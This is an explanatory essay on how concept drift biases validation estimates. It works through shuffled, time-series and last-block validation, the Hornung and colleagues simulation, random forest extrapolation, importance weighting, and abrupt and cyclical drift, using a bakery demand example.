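Averaging the rounds also discards their order. The drift component of the café model rises from 1.1 to 36.1 over the eleven rounds, and an analyst who plots the scores in order may notice the rise. With 100 orders per round and a noise variance of 100, each score has a standard error of about 14, so only strong drift would stand out. Many methods for data streams detect such a rise automatically and then retrain the model. They use the interleaved test-then-train error, the loss on each new example before the model learns from it.

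Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, examined when this is justified. The optimal loss is the lowest expected loss that any model of the chosen type could achieve in a given period. They found that if the optimal loss stays constant and the learning algorithm is consistent, the trained model's loss rises if and only if a model trained on the new data would do better.

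If the optimal loss changes, the rule can fail either way. For example, a classifier might assign every input above a cutoff to class 1 and the rest to class 0.

- *The error rises, but retraining is useless.* At first, input 0 always belongs to class 0 and input 1 always to class 1, and a cutoff of 0.5 makes no mistakes. Then a third of the labels flip at random. The error rate jumps from zero to a third, but no other cutoff would do better.
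- *The error stays the same, but retraining would help.* A quarter of the examples have input −1 and class 0, a quarter have input 1 and class 1, and the remaining half have input 0 and are split evenly between the classes. A cutoff of −0.5 gets a quarter of the examples wrong, and no cutoff does better. Then the class 1 examples at input 0 move to 0.5. The old cutoff still gets a quarter wrong, but a cutoff of 0.25 would now get everything right.

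P(y given x) changes in both cases, so both are label drift. In the first, the error exaggerates the need for a new model, and in the second it hides that need. Hinder and colleagues also show that the first failure can occur only if the optimal loss rises, since otherwise a higher error does mean that the model is no longer the best available. The second can occur only if the optimal loss falls, since otherwise a model that is no longer the best will always show a higher error.

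One model's error is not enough to tell whether the optimal loss has changed. The bakery could find out by training a second model only on recent orders and comparing the two on orders that neither has seen. If café orders have only become more erratic, the new model will do no better than the old one.

A rise in the error also does not identify the kind of drift. Hinder and colleagues tested eight types of model on eleven datasets in which they controlled the drift. Label drift and feature drift each reduced accuracy in almost every case. Models trained on a mixture of data from before and after the change did better than models trained on old data alone, but under label drift they were still less accurate than models trained and tested on data without drift. A growing window produces this kind of mixture after every change.

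## What did the simulation study of these methods find?

Simulation lets researchers check a validation score against future data without waiting for it, because they write the rule that generates the data and can produce as many future observations as they need. Hornung and colleagues used simulations to compare the validation methods under drift, and say they were the first to do so. They posted the study as a preprint in October 2023. The version published in Statistical Science in August 2026 added a study on real data and another author, Florian Dumpert of Germany's Federal Statistical Office.

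They expected a trade-off. Shuffled cross-validation tests on every observation, so its score should be steady from one data set to the next but too low. Last-block validation tests on a small part of the data, so its score should be about right on average but noisy. Time-series cross-validation should fall in between. Gama and colleagues had already argued for using shuffled cross-validation only on data whose distribution does not change, but they were writing about endless data streams, where every method has plenty of test data and steadiness matters little. With a few hundred observations, a steady score that is a little too low might be more useful than an unbiased but noisy one.

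### The simulated data

Time t runs from 0 to 1 and has ten equal parts, which Hornung and colleagues call seasons. The analyst has data from the first eight and needs predictions for the last two. Each outcome follows the rule

y = β₀(t) + 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ + ε

The features are normally distributed with variance 1. The models also receive two features, x₄ and x₅, that have no effect on y. Label drift consists of linear changes over time in both the intercept β₀(t) and the variance of the noise ε. The means of x₁, x₂ and x₃ also change linearly, which produces the feature drift.

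Each kind of drift has four strengths: none, weak, medium-strong and strong. Hornung and colleagues give the values in the supplement. Without label drift, the intercept stays at 0 and the noise variance at 1. With label drift, both rise from these values to 2 (weak), 4 (medium-strong) or 8 (strong) by t = 1.

Without drift, the features contribute a variance of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 to the outcome and the noise contributes 1, so a good model explains 90% of the variance. The features' contribution has a standard deviation of 3. Over the eight training seasons, strong label drift raises the intercept by 6.4, more than twice that standard deviation, and weak label drift raises it by 1.6, about half of it. The date is not an input, so if only the labels drift, a model cannot learn that the intercept is rising.

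The training sets had 100, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 observations at evenly spaced times, so each season held about 12 to 375 observations, depending on the sample size. Hornung and colleagues combined these four sample sizes with four strengths of label drift and four of feature drift, which gave 64 settings. For each setting, they simulated 100 data sets, fitted a linear model and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to each data set, and measured the squared error.

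### Five estimates and five true errors

They compared five ways of estimating the error.

| Method | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 8-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times | random seven-eighths of seasons 1–8 | the other eighth |
| Time-series cross-validation | season 1; seasons 1–2; … ; seasons 1–7 | season 2; season 3; … ; season 8 |
| Time-series cross-validation with a one-season buffer | season 1; seasons 1–2; … ; seasons 1–6 | season 3; season 4; … ; season 8 |
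| Last-block validation | seasons 1–7 | season 8 |
| Last-block validation with a one-season buffer | seasons 1–6 | season 8 |

The simulation study used eight folds for the shuffled version so that each fold would be the same size as a season. The versions without a buffer estimate the error just after training, and those with a buffer estimate the error in season ten, the season after next.

To measure the true error, they trained a model on all eight seasons and, without retraining it, tested it on 200,000 new observations at each of five points: the end of season eight, and the middle and end of seasons nine and ten.

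### What came out

Shuffled cross-validation was strongly optimistic in most settings. For random forests, it was accurate only in the 4 of 64 settings with no drift. For linear models, it was also accurate when only the features drifted, for a total of 16 settings. These proportions are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in practice, because the study included drift in 60 of the 64 settings.

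Time-series cross-validation was only slightly less optimistic than standard cross-validation. Under medium-strong and strong label drift, its error estimates were much lower than the true error at the end of training. Time-series cross-validation with a buffer behaved similarly and strongly underestimated the error in season ten.

Last-block validation was the only method that was nearly unbiased in every setting, though its error estimates were sometimes slightly too high. In many settings, however, the estimates were accurate only for the end of season eight, because the true error rose quickly afterwards. They also varied a lot between data sets, especially with small samples. With a buffer, last-block validation gave reasonable estimates for the start or middle of season ten in many cases, but its estimates were too low in many settings with strong label drift. Hornung and colleagues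 describe this downward bias as not very strong.

### The same results by calculation

One part of the design is simple enough to work out on paper, and the result explains most of these findings. Take the linear model, label drift only, and enough data to ignore estimation error. The model then gets all the feature effects right, and its intercept settles at the average of β₀(t) over its training period. Under strong label drift β₀(t) is 8t, so a model trained up to t = 0.8 has an intercept of 3.2. Its expected squared error at time t is

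(1 + 7t) + (8t − 3.2)²

where 1 + 7t is the noise variance and (8t − 3.2)² is the drift component. The same method gives the expected score of each validation scheme. Without drift, every entry in the table would be 1.0.

| Expected squared error | Weak label drift | Medium-strong | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | 1.6 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| Time-series cross-validation | 1.7 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
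| Last-block validation | 2.4 | 5.8 | 16.5 |
| **True error, end of season 8** | 2.4 | 6.0 | 16.8 |
| Time-series cross-validation with buffer | 2.0 | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| Last-block validation with buffer | 2.6 | 6.5 | 19.3 |
| **True error, end of season 9** | 2.9 | 7.7 | 23.3 |
| **True error, middle of season 10** | 3.2 | 8.7 | 27.0 |
| **True error, end of season 10** | 3.4 | 9.8 | 31.0 |

The methods rank in the order that Hornung and colleagues describe. Under strong label drift, the shuffled cross-validation score is 57% below the true error at the end of training and the time-series cross-validation score is 47% below it, so keeping the data in time order closes only a small part of the gap. The last-block validation score is 2% below the true error.

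The sizes of the errors can also be checked, but only roughly, because the published results are boxplots without a table of medians. In the supplement's plots for linear models without feature drift, at the two larger sample sizes, the error axes have marks up to 3.5 for weak, 10 for medium-strong and 30 for strong label drift. The largest true errors in the calculation are 3.4, 9.8 and 31.0, respectively. This confirms the scale of the errors but not the exact position of each method.

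The shuffled cross-validation score of 7.2 consists of 3.8 from noise and 3.4 from drift. At the end of training, the true figures are 6.6 for noise and 10.2 for drift, so the drift component is again three times as large as in the score. The rising intercept accounts for 6.8 of the 9.6 gap, and the growing noise accounts for 2.8. Under weak drift, noise accounts for almost half of the gap, because the drift component grows with the square of the drift's strength, while the noise grows only roughly in proportion to it.

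The rising intercept and the growing noise need different remedies. If the linear model had the date as a sixth input, it could follow the intercept exactly and the drift component would disappear, but the noise would still grow. The shuffled score would then be 3.8, which is 42% below the true error of 6.6 at the end of training and even further below the true error of 8.0 two seasons later.

Under strong label drift, the seven rounds of time-series cross-validation have expected scores of 2.7, 4.2, 6.1, 8.2, 10.7, 13.4 and 16.5, which average 8.8. Only the seventh round, which is the last-block score, comes near the true error of 16.8.

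**Last-block validation.** This method trains on one season less than the final model and tests on data from before the end of season eight, but the effects of these two differences on the drift component cancel, so its error estimate is only slightly too low. The drift component depends on the time between the middle of the training period and the test. The final model trains on eight seasons, so at the end of season eight it is four seasons past the middle of its training data. The validation model trains on seven seasons, with the middle at 3.5, and the middle of its test season is at 7.5, which is also four seasons later. The drift component is therefore 10.2 in both cases. The estimate is still slightly low because there is slightly less noise in the middle of season eight than at the end.

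The cancellation is exact only under steady drift, and only at a single moment. The true error is already 19.9 in the middle of season nine. It averages 20.0 over that season and 23.5 over both future seasons. An analyst who took the last-block score of 16.5 as the error over the period of use would therefore underestimate it by 17% for one season and 30% for two.

**Buffered last-block validation.** The same arithmetic shows why the buffered score did not match the error in season ten. The validation model skips season seven, so the middle of its training data is at 3 and the middle of its test data is at 7.5, which is 4.5 seasons later. The final model is the same distance past the middle of its own training data in mid-season nine, when its true error is 19.9, which the buffered score of 19.3 estimates well. A one-season buffer moves the point at which the score is accurate forward by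 only half a season, because leaving a season out also shortens the training set, and a model with a shorter history has less outdated data.

"Not very strong" is a generous description in this case, since the buffered score is 17% below the true error at the start of season ten and 29% below it in the middle. The buffered time-series score is worse, at 56% too low in mid-season ten. Matching the drift component there would require leaving out three seasons, training on seasons 1–4 and testing on season 8. The expected score would then be 25.7, against 27.0. This works only because the model weights old and new data equally and the drift is steady.

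Hornung and colleagues' milder verdict also covers the settings where features drifted along with the labels, and there the errors were smaller.

### Small samples and weak drift

The calculation leaves out random variation, which greatly affects last-block validation. With 100 observations, season eight contains only 12 or 13, so under strong label drift the standard error of the last-block score is about 5. Scores of 11 and 22 would both be unremarkable when the true error is 16.8. With 3,000 observations, the standard error is about 0.9.

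Hornung and colleagues conclude that last-block estimates were much closer to the truth despite this variation, because the other two methods had such large biases. The calculation supports this for strong label drift, even with 100 observations, because the last-block score's typical error of 5 is much smaller than the shuffled score's constant error of nearly 10. For weak label drift with 100 observations, the last-block score has a standard error of about 0.9 and the shuffled score is about 0.8 too low, so neither is plainly better. With 500 observations, the last-block standard error falls to about 0.4, and last-block validation is again more accurate.

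Small samples also make time-series cross-validation overestimate the error when there is little or no drift, because its early rounds have so little training data. With 100 observations, the first round fits the six coefficients of a five-feature linear model to about a dozen data points. Without drift, the expected error in that round is about 2.1, twice the noise variance. The average over all seven rounds is 1.28, while the final model's true error is 1.06, and the first round accounts for more than half of the difference. With 3,000 observations, the difference almost disappears.

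The pessimism that Hornung and colleagues found under weak drift doesn't fit the calculation for linear models when the labels drift. Even with 100 observations, that calculation gives a time-series score of about 2.1 and a true error at the end of training of about 2.5, so the score is still optimistic. Their description probably fits random forests better. A forest trained on a dozen observations may do little better than predicting the mean, which gives an error of 10 in this process without drift. One or two rounds like that are enough to raise the average score above the true error.

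### How far the results reach

All the data sets came from one family of processes, with linear effects, normal distributions and linear drift. Hornung and colleagues list other things they could have varied, including the number of features and folds, non-linear effects, categorical features and other learners such as neural networks. For this reason, they drew only general conclusions. The study also did not include a rolling training window.

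The drift continued throughout the simulation. Hornung and colleagues acknowledge that in practice stable periods often come before and after a period of drift, but they wanted to see how well the methods estimate the error one and two seasons ahead, and without further drift the two seasons would have had the same true error. Continuing drift makes last-block validation look worse at long horizons than it would after a drift that ends. If the strong label drift had stopped at the end of season eight, the true error would have stayed at 16.8, so the plain last-block score would have been right for both future seasons and the buffered score of 19.3 would have been 14% too high. The shuffled score would still have been 57% too low, but the case for using a buffer depends on the drift continuing.

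The simulation measured squared error, which makes the methods' underestimates look larger than they would on other scales. Squaring gives most weight to the largest misses, which drift produces after training. For the linear model under strong label drift, the expected absolute error is 2.2 in shuffled cross-validation and 3.5 at the end of training, so cross-validation underestimates it by 37%, compared with 57% for squared error. The simulation had no classification task, where every mistake counts equally however far off the model was, so the sizes of the biases do not carry over to error rates.

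Hornung and colleagues expect last-block validation to work for abrupt drift as well, because it still follows their matching principle, but they did not test this, since they simulated only incremental drift. They also note that nobody has surveyed real data sets to find out what drift typically looks like, so there is no agreed standard for a realistic simulation of drift.

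## When is drift in the features alone enough to mislead?

In the simulation, the random forests had shuffled scores that were too low whenever the features drifted. The linear models fit the common view that feature drift is harmless because it leaves P(y given x), the relation a model learns, unchanged. According to *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022), such drift does not degrade a model, and the reason to detect it is that it can raise false alarms and cause needless retraining.

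Hornung and colleagues point out that the common view holds only under two conditions. The model must be correctly specified, meaning that some choice of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outcome. The new inputs must also stay within the range of the training data, or the model must extrapolate correctly beyond it. *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) makes a similar point about classifiers. Feature drift leaves the true boundary between the classes unchanged, but the boundary a classifier has learned may not suit the new inputs.

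When both conditions hold, feature drift costs little. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that for many correctly specified models, no method beats an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the old data by more than a constant factor. The model's extra error on the new inputs is roughly proportional to

Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

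where n is the number of training observations, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much one old or one new observation reveals about the parameters. Without drift, the trace Tr is simply the number of parameters, which is 6 for the simulation's linear model. Under the strongest feature drift, it is about 11 at the end of season ten. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the extra error therefore rises from about 0.06 to 0.11, which is barely visible.

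Even the best possible model can have a misleading score if some inputs are harder to predict than others and their share changes. Suppose the bakery model's average squared error is 1 for households of up to four people and 9 for households of five, because large families' orders vary more. Households of five placed 10% of past orders but will place 40% of future ones because a new housing estate is filling up. The shuffled score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, but the true error will be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2, even though no household has changed its habits. If small households moved in instead, the score would overstate the error.

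Feature drift alone also lowered accuracy in experiments by Hinder and colleagues, who created the drift by dividing the input space into regions with a random decision tree. But once the training data included examples from after the drift, most comparisons with the no-drift baseline were inconclusive. This was not the case under label drift. The difference suggests that the models had lacked data from the new regions and that the old data were still valid.

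### What a forest does outside its range

A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write the prediction as Σ w_i Y_i, where the Y_i are the training outcomes and the weights w_i are never negative and sum to 1. A forest therefore cannot predict a value above the largest training outcome or below the smallest.

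Like the café tree after December, a random forest keeps predicting the same value once an input passes the last point where its trees split on that input. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) used a random forest to predict the sizes of planets. The paper varied the mass of one planet's star while holding the other inputs fixed, and the predicted size was the same for every stellar mass above 1.6 times the Sun's.

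Suppose the bakery also supplies a banqueting hall, which orders one loaf for every table booked, with a noise variance of 4. The number of tables rises by 2 a month, from 20 to 44 over the year. The rule never changes, so this is pure feature drift. Under shuffling, a forest that splits the range finely only has to interpolate, so its score is about 4. After the year ends, the forest keeps predicting 44 loaves. If the number of tables rises by b a month, the forest's predictions are too low by bh loaves after h months, and the drift component of its error is b²h². With b = 2, this is 36 after three months and 576 after a year.

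Time-series cross-validation and last-block validation do better here because each tests the forest on the month right after its training data. The drift component in that month averages 1.3, which is correct for month 13 but not for later months if the forest isn't retrained.

A straight line fitted to the same orders extrapolates perfectly, but only because the true relationship is linear. Hornung and colleagues note that a linear model can describe moderate curvature reasonably well within the observed range but gets worse the further it extrapolates. Suppose instead that larger parties share their bread, so the average order for x tables is x − 0.01(x − 20)² loaves. Within the year's range, the best straight line has an average squared misfit of only 0.18, which is hard to detect when the noise variance is 4. The table shows each model's expected squared error, excluding estimation error.

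| Model and true relation | Shuffled score | Just after training | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, straight truth | 4.0 | 4.0 | 40 | 148 | 580 |
| Line, straight truth | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Forest, curved truth | 4.0 | 4.0 | 11.6 | 27 | 49 |
| Line, curved truth | 4.2 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 32 | 160 |

The shuffled scores are nearly identical, but after a year the errors range from 4 to 580. When the true relationship is curved, the forest does better than the line because orders level off, which makes the forest's constant prediction less wrong than the line's rising one. For any parabola, the straight line's squared misfit is five times its in-range average at the edge of the range, and about 845 times that average one full range-width beyond the edge.

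Both kinds of failure have occurred in forecasts of crop yields. Zhang and colleagues predicted corn yields in Iowa counties from weather and soil data. For 2015, their random forest's typical error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of linear regression. They give two reasons: some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data, and yields have risen over time with better seed and technology, so a forest cannot predict a record harvest. *Semiparametric panel data models using neural networks* (2017) reports a mean squared error of 1,197 for a forest's predictions of 2015 yields, which were far too low. A penalised linear model had an error of 609, and its predictions were slightly too high, probably because it relied too heavily on the time trend.

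Whether rising yields count as feature drift or label drift depends on whether the year is an input. If the model omits the year, the same weather produces more corn than before, which is label drift. If the year is included, the relation between inputs and yield can stay fixed, and the change becomes feature drift in which every future input lies outside the known range. Adding the year therefore replaces the problem of outdated data with one of extrapolation. To handle this, Zhang and colleagues fit a penalised linear regression first and then train a random forest on its residuals. In their simulations, this did far better than a plain random forest when the test inputs often lay outside the training range.

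### Feature drift in the simulation

The supplement's plots indicate that feature drift alone affected the forests much more than the linear models. With 3,000 observations and a noise variance of 1, the highest mark on the forests' error axis is 1.6 without drift, 1.9 with weak feature drift, 2.5 with medium-strong drift and 7 with strong drift. For linear models, it is between 1.1 and 1.3 in all four cases. These marks show only the scale of the errors.

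By the end of season ten, strong feature drift has raised the mean of x₁ by 8 and the mean of x₂ by 4, and lowered the mean of x₃ by 8. With coefficients of 2, −1 and 2, these changes mostly cancel, and the average outcome falls by only 4. The forests probably did badly because most inputs in season ten lie near or beyond the edge of the training data. In that region, a forest cannot distinguish a high x₁ from an even higher one, so it loses much of the information the features carry about the outcome. Hornung and colleagues conclude that researchers may be wrong to worry so little about feature drift.

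### Features that reveal the time

Hornung and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that stronger feature drift lowered both the true and the estimated errors when label drift was medium or strong. They attribute this to their design, in which the intercept rises over time while the combined effect of the features falls. The linear predictor is the sum of the two, so it varies less than it would without feature drift.

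Under strong label drift, the variance of the linear predictor over the training period is 12.4 without feature drift and 9.9 with strong feature drift. This difference cannot explain why the linear models improved, because a model with the correct coefficients already accounts for the features, however much they vary, and would still have the same error from the moving intercept.

A better explanation is that drifting features indicate the time, as the flour price did for the café tree. A high value of x₁ suggests a late date, when the intercept is also high. Under strong drift of both kinds, least squares therefore changes the three coefficients from 2, −1 and 2 to about 2.4, −0.8 and 1.6. The fitted intercept is then 0.4 instead of 3.2, and the features account for most of the rise.

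This can be calculated. If the means of the three features change at rates m₁, m₂ and m₃, then together they estimate the time t with an error variance of 1/S, where S = m₁² + m₂² + m₃². Over the training period, t has a variance of V = 0.8²/12 = 0.053. The regression gives the features' estimate of t a weight of k = V/(V + 1/S). For strong label drift, the expected squared error at time t is

(1 + 7t) + 64 × [(1 − k)²(t − 0.4)² + k²/S]

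Without feature drift, k is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier one for the linear model. Under strong feature drift, S is 64 + 16 + 64 = 144 and k is 0.88. The table compares these results to the highest tick marks on the error axes of the supplement's plots for linear models with 3,000 observations.

| Feature drift, with strong label drift | Shuffled score | True error, end of season 8 | True error, end of season 10 | Highest mark in the plots |
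|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 16.8 | 31.0 | 30 |
| Weak | 6.1 | 12.0 | 19.3 | 20 |
| Medium-strong | 5.0 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12 |
| Strong | 4.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 9 |

The calculated errors fall at the same rate as the axes shrink, which the variance explanation does not predict. Compared with no feature drift, weak feature drift reduces the variance of the linear predictor by only 0.8, but it reduces the true error at the end of training by 4.8. Without label drift, strong feature drift raises that variance from 9 to 9.9, yet the linear models' errors hardly change.

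A simulation in which the mean of x₂ falls instead of rising could show which explanation is right. The features' combined effect would then rise along with the intercept, and the variance of the linear predictor would be 16.7. Under the variance explanation, the errors would be larger than without feature drift. Under the time explanation, they would be exactly those in the last row, because only the squares of the rates matter.

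For forests, the highest marks are 30, 20, 15 and 20 as feature drift strengthens. The errors seem to fall and then rise, as expected if the features reveal the time but the inputs eventually drift outside the range the forest was trained on.

The shuffled score is still too low in every row. Under strong drift of both kinds, it is 41% below the true error at the end of training, and the growing noise accounts for 2.8 of the 2.9 gap. Two seasons later, the gap is 4.5, and noise accounts for 4.2 of it.

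Like the tree that split on the flour price, the linear model would fail if the features stopped tracking time. If the features returned to their starting values at the end of season eight and the intercept stayed where it was, the model's error would be 43, although its shuffled score would still be 4.2. A model trained without feature drift would have an error of 16.8.

### Weighting the past to resemble the future

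If the only problem is that future inputs come in a different mix, the analyst can correct the score by giving more weight to past observations of the kinds that will become more common. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed this for k-fold cross-validation. They multiply each test loss by the ratio of the input's future density to its past density:

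score = (1/k) Σ_j (1/|T_j|) Σ_{(x, y) in T_j} [p_future(x) / p_past(x)] × L(y, f_j(x))

Here k is the number of folds, T_j is the j-th fold, and f_j is the model trained on the other folds. In the housing estate example, the weight is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for households of five and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for all others. The weighted score is 0.9 × 0.67 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 × 9 = 4.2, which equals the true future error.

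An expectation over past inputs multiplies the weighted loss at each x by p_past(x), which cancels the denominator of the weight and leaves the expectation over future inputs. With one observation per fold, the score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the error of a model trained on n − 1 observations. This holds for any model and loss function as long as P(y given x) does not change, so the method does not correct for label drift.

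In one test, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points on a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly the fit should favour training points near the test region. Over 1,000 repetitions, the fits chosen by ordinary cross-validation had an average test error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for a weighted version, which was close to the best possible 0.069. The gain was smaller on 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, where the weighted version led to a lower error in three sets and the same error in the other eleven.

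The method requires knowing the distribution of future inputs. For the brain recordings, Sugiyama and colleagues estimated it from unlabelled signals in the first half of each test session. A bakery might know who is moving into the housing estate, but many analysts have no such information about their future inputs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the method as a way to get unbiased validation, but in its experiments every model is tuned on the original data alone, because practitioners must tune their models before deployment.

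### When past and future inputs do not overlap

Sugiyama and colleagues assume that the density ratio is known and is finite at the training inputs. They say their method is for "weak" extrapolation, into regions with few training samples rather than none.

Even when past and future inputs overlap, the weights can be very uneven. Suppose a normally distributed feature keeps its variance, but its mean moves by δ standard deviations. The average squared weight is then exp(δ²), so n weighted observations are worth roughly n/exp(δ²) ordinary ones. A thousand observations are worth about 370 after a shift of one standard deviation, 18 after two, and less than one after three. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), a single training point can dominate a weighted fit, and the theoretical guarantees require a finite average squared weight, which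 real data often lack. Analysts can reduce the instability by raising the weights to a power below 1, but this also corrects less of the drift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on unknowns such as the severity of the drift and the amount of noise in the data.

The weighted score is always too low when some future inputs never occurred in the past. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved this for classifiers whose loss is always positive. Only past observations get weights, so the score leaves out the loss on those inputs. If the bakery had never served a household of five, its weighted score would be 0.6 instead of 4.2. The banqueting hall is an extreme case because next year's bookings run from 44 to 68 tables, and last year's never went above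 44. Every past order therefore has a weight of zero, and the forest gets a perfect score of 0.

Fang and colleagues propose collecting a few labelled examples from the new regions and adding their loss separately, but an analyst validating a model before the future data arrive has no such examples.

Without overlap between the old and new inputs, we can't check that only the features have drifted. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measures of change in P(y given x) are then undefined, because the data do not determine what P(y given x) was for inputs that never occurred. Nobody booked 60 tables last year, so we can't tell from the records whether the hall would have ordered 60 loaves.

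Chen and Xia instead pair past inputs with future ones, favouring pairs that are close together, and compare the outcomes. This measure can be estimated from data, but it no longer separates the two kinds of drift. In the banqueting hall example, the measure would give an average change of 24 loaves in P(y given x), although the hall still orders one loaf per table.

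## How do the timing and shape of the drift change the bias?

Most of the calculations so far assumed a level that rises by the same amount every month. In that case, the shuffled score just after training contains a third of the true drift component, however fast the level rises. The ratio is not fixed when the change comes all at once, or comes and goes.

### A single jump

Suppose a supermarket opens beside the cafés that the bakery supplies, and the average order drops at once by D loaves and stays there. The drop comes after a fraction c of the training period, and the model always predicts the mean of its training orders. A share c of those orders date from before the drop, so the prediction is cD above the new level. With enough orders to ignore estimation error,

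true drift component = c²D²

Shuffled cross-validation measures how far the training orders lie from their own mean. A share c of them are at the old level and a share 1 − c at the new one, so

shuffled drift component = c(1 − c)D²

The two are equal if the drop comes halfway through the record. If it comes later, the score is too low by c(2c − 1)D², a gap that grows to D² as the drop approaches the end of the record. If it comes earlier, the score is too high by at most D²/8.

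The next table divides the training period into eight blocks, like the eight seasons in Hornung and colleagues' simulation. It gives the drift component in units of D².

| When the jump comes | Shuffled | Time-series, growing window | Last block | True value after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 0.109 | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| After block 4 | 0.250 | 0.344 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| After block 6 | 0.188 | 0.248 | 0.735 | 0.563 |
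| After block 7 | 0.109 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 0.766 |
| Halfway through block 8 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 0.879 |
| After the data end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shuffled score is 0.109 whether the jump comes after the first block or the seventh, although the true value is 49 times larger for the late jump. The growing window does little better with late jumps. Most of its rounds end before the jump and have a drift component of zero, and these zeros pull down the average, since only one or two rounds come after the jump. If the bakery updated the model after every order, the growing-window average would be exactly c(1 − c), the same as under shuffling.

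Hornung and colleagues expected last-block validation to suit abrupt drift as well as steady drift, but the table supports them only in part. If the jump comes before the last block, the last-block estimate is always (8/7)² = 1.31 times the true value, because the final model trains on the newest block, which consists entirely of orders from after the jump, and the validation model does not. The estimate is too high, which is the safer direction. If the jump comes during the last block, part of the test data still follows the old conditions, and the estimate becomes too low once the jump falls more than about a fifth of the way through the block.

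When the jump occurs at a uniformly random moment in the training period, the true drift component averages 0.333. The shuffled score averages 0.167, the growing window 0.229 and the last block 0.354. Last-block validation is about right on average, but in roughly one case in ten it is too low, sometimes by nearly the whole jump. A shorter last block makes these underestimates rarer but the score noisier.

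The American earnings data that Baranovski studied contain a real case of a change just after the validation data end. Education overtook sex as the best predictor of pay in 1983, but the validation rounds for a model to be used that year tested only on years up to 1982, so every way of weighting them favoured sex. With 2,000 workers a year, using the last round alone selected education almost immediately, whereas weights that halved every five years took until 1988 and equal weights until 1990. The mistake added little error at first, because education's lead in 1983 was only 0.005, against an error of about 0.28. By 1990 the lead had grown to 0.02.

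### Models that forget the old level

These figures are for a model that gives every order the same weight. A decision tree with the date as an input can split at the jump and predict the new level from only the newer orders. The drift component is then close to zero in both its true error and its shuffled score, but the forward-looking methods overestimate its error. If the jump falls between blocks 7 and 8, the last-block score is too high by D², because the validation model was trained only on orders from before the jump. The growing-window score is too high by D²/7.

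However, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that a forecaster can do better by keeping some of the data from before a jump than by discarding all of it, because the old data add bias but reduce variance. Suppose the average order drops by 2 loaves, the noise variance is 100, and the bakery has only 20 orders from after the drop. The table shows the expected squared error of the estimated level, which adds to the noise variance.

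| Orders used to estimate the new level | Added error |
|---|---|
| The 20 since the drop | 5.0 |
| Those 20 and the last 30 before the drop | 3.4 |
| All 1,200 of the year | 4.0 |

If the drop is 12 loaves instead of 2, adding even one old order makes the estimate worse. According to *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, the best window depends on the size of the break and how long ago it happened, among other things. So for some time after a small jump, a sensible model will often be trained on both old and new data, and its shuffled score will be too low or too high depending on when the jump happened.

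Testing these calculations with real learners would require many copies of the same series that differ only in where the jump occurs. Many generators of artificial data cannot guarantee this, because adding a jump can also change the random numbers used for the rest of the series. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that adds jumps, outliers and gaps after generating the base series, so the underlying series stays the same.

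### Cycles

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls recurring drift cyclical if the conditions return in a fixed order, as a city's weather does over the four seasons. A person's use of a phone app at home and at work also recurs, but it isn't cyclical in this sense because it depends on when the person arrives at each place.

Suppose café orders follow a yearly wave that rises to 6 loaves above the average and falls to 6 below it, and that the bakery has several full years of data. The model predicts the overall mean. The shuffled drift component is 6²/2 = 18. The true drift component is 36 at the peak and at the trough, and 0 when orders cross their average. Its average over the year is 18, so the shuffled score is right for a model that stays in use for a whole number of years but wrong in most individual months.

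Last-block validation on a single month has the opposite problem, because it measures only one phase of the cycle. If the last month is centred on the point where orders cross their average, the drift component of the score is 0.8, but it rises to 9.4 in the following month and averages 18 over the next year. If the last month is centred on the peak, the drift component is 35 and falls to 27 a month later. A test block as long as the cycle fixes this.

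Shuffled cross-validation is much more misleading when the data cover less than a full cycle. If the bakery has records only from the busy half of the wave, the shuffled drift component is 3.4. Over the following half, when orders are below their average, the true drift component is 62, or 18 times as large. The bakery cannot tell from its records whether they show half a cycle or a lasting rise and fall.

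Even a strong cycle may cause little bias when the inputs reveal its phase. Solar power rises and falls every day and every year. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) compares four ways of validating one tree-based model of solar output. The model's typical error, as a share of a reference value, was 11.02% under shuffled 10-fold cross-validation and 11.61% to 11.69% under three schemes that respect time, so the shuffled estimate was only about 6% too low. The gap appeared mainly when the inputs included lagged and daily values that neighbouring hours share, which suggests that it came more from interpolation in time than from the cycle. With weather as the only input, all four schemes agreed to within a quarter of a percentage point.

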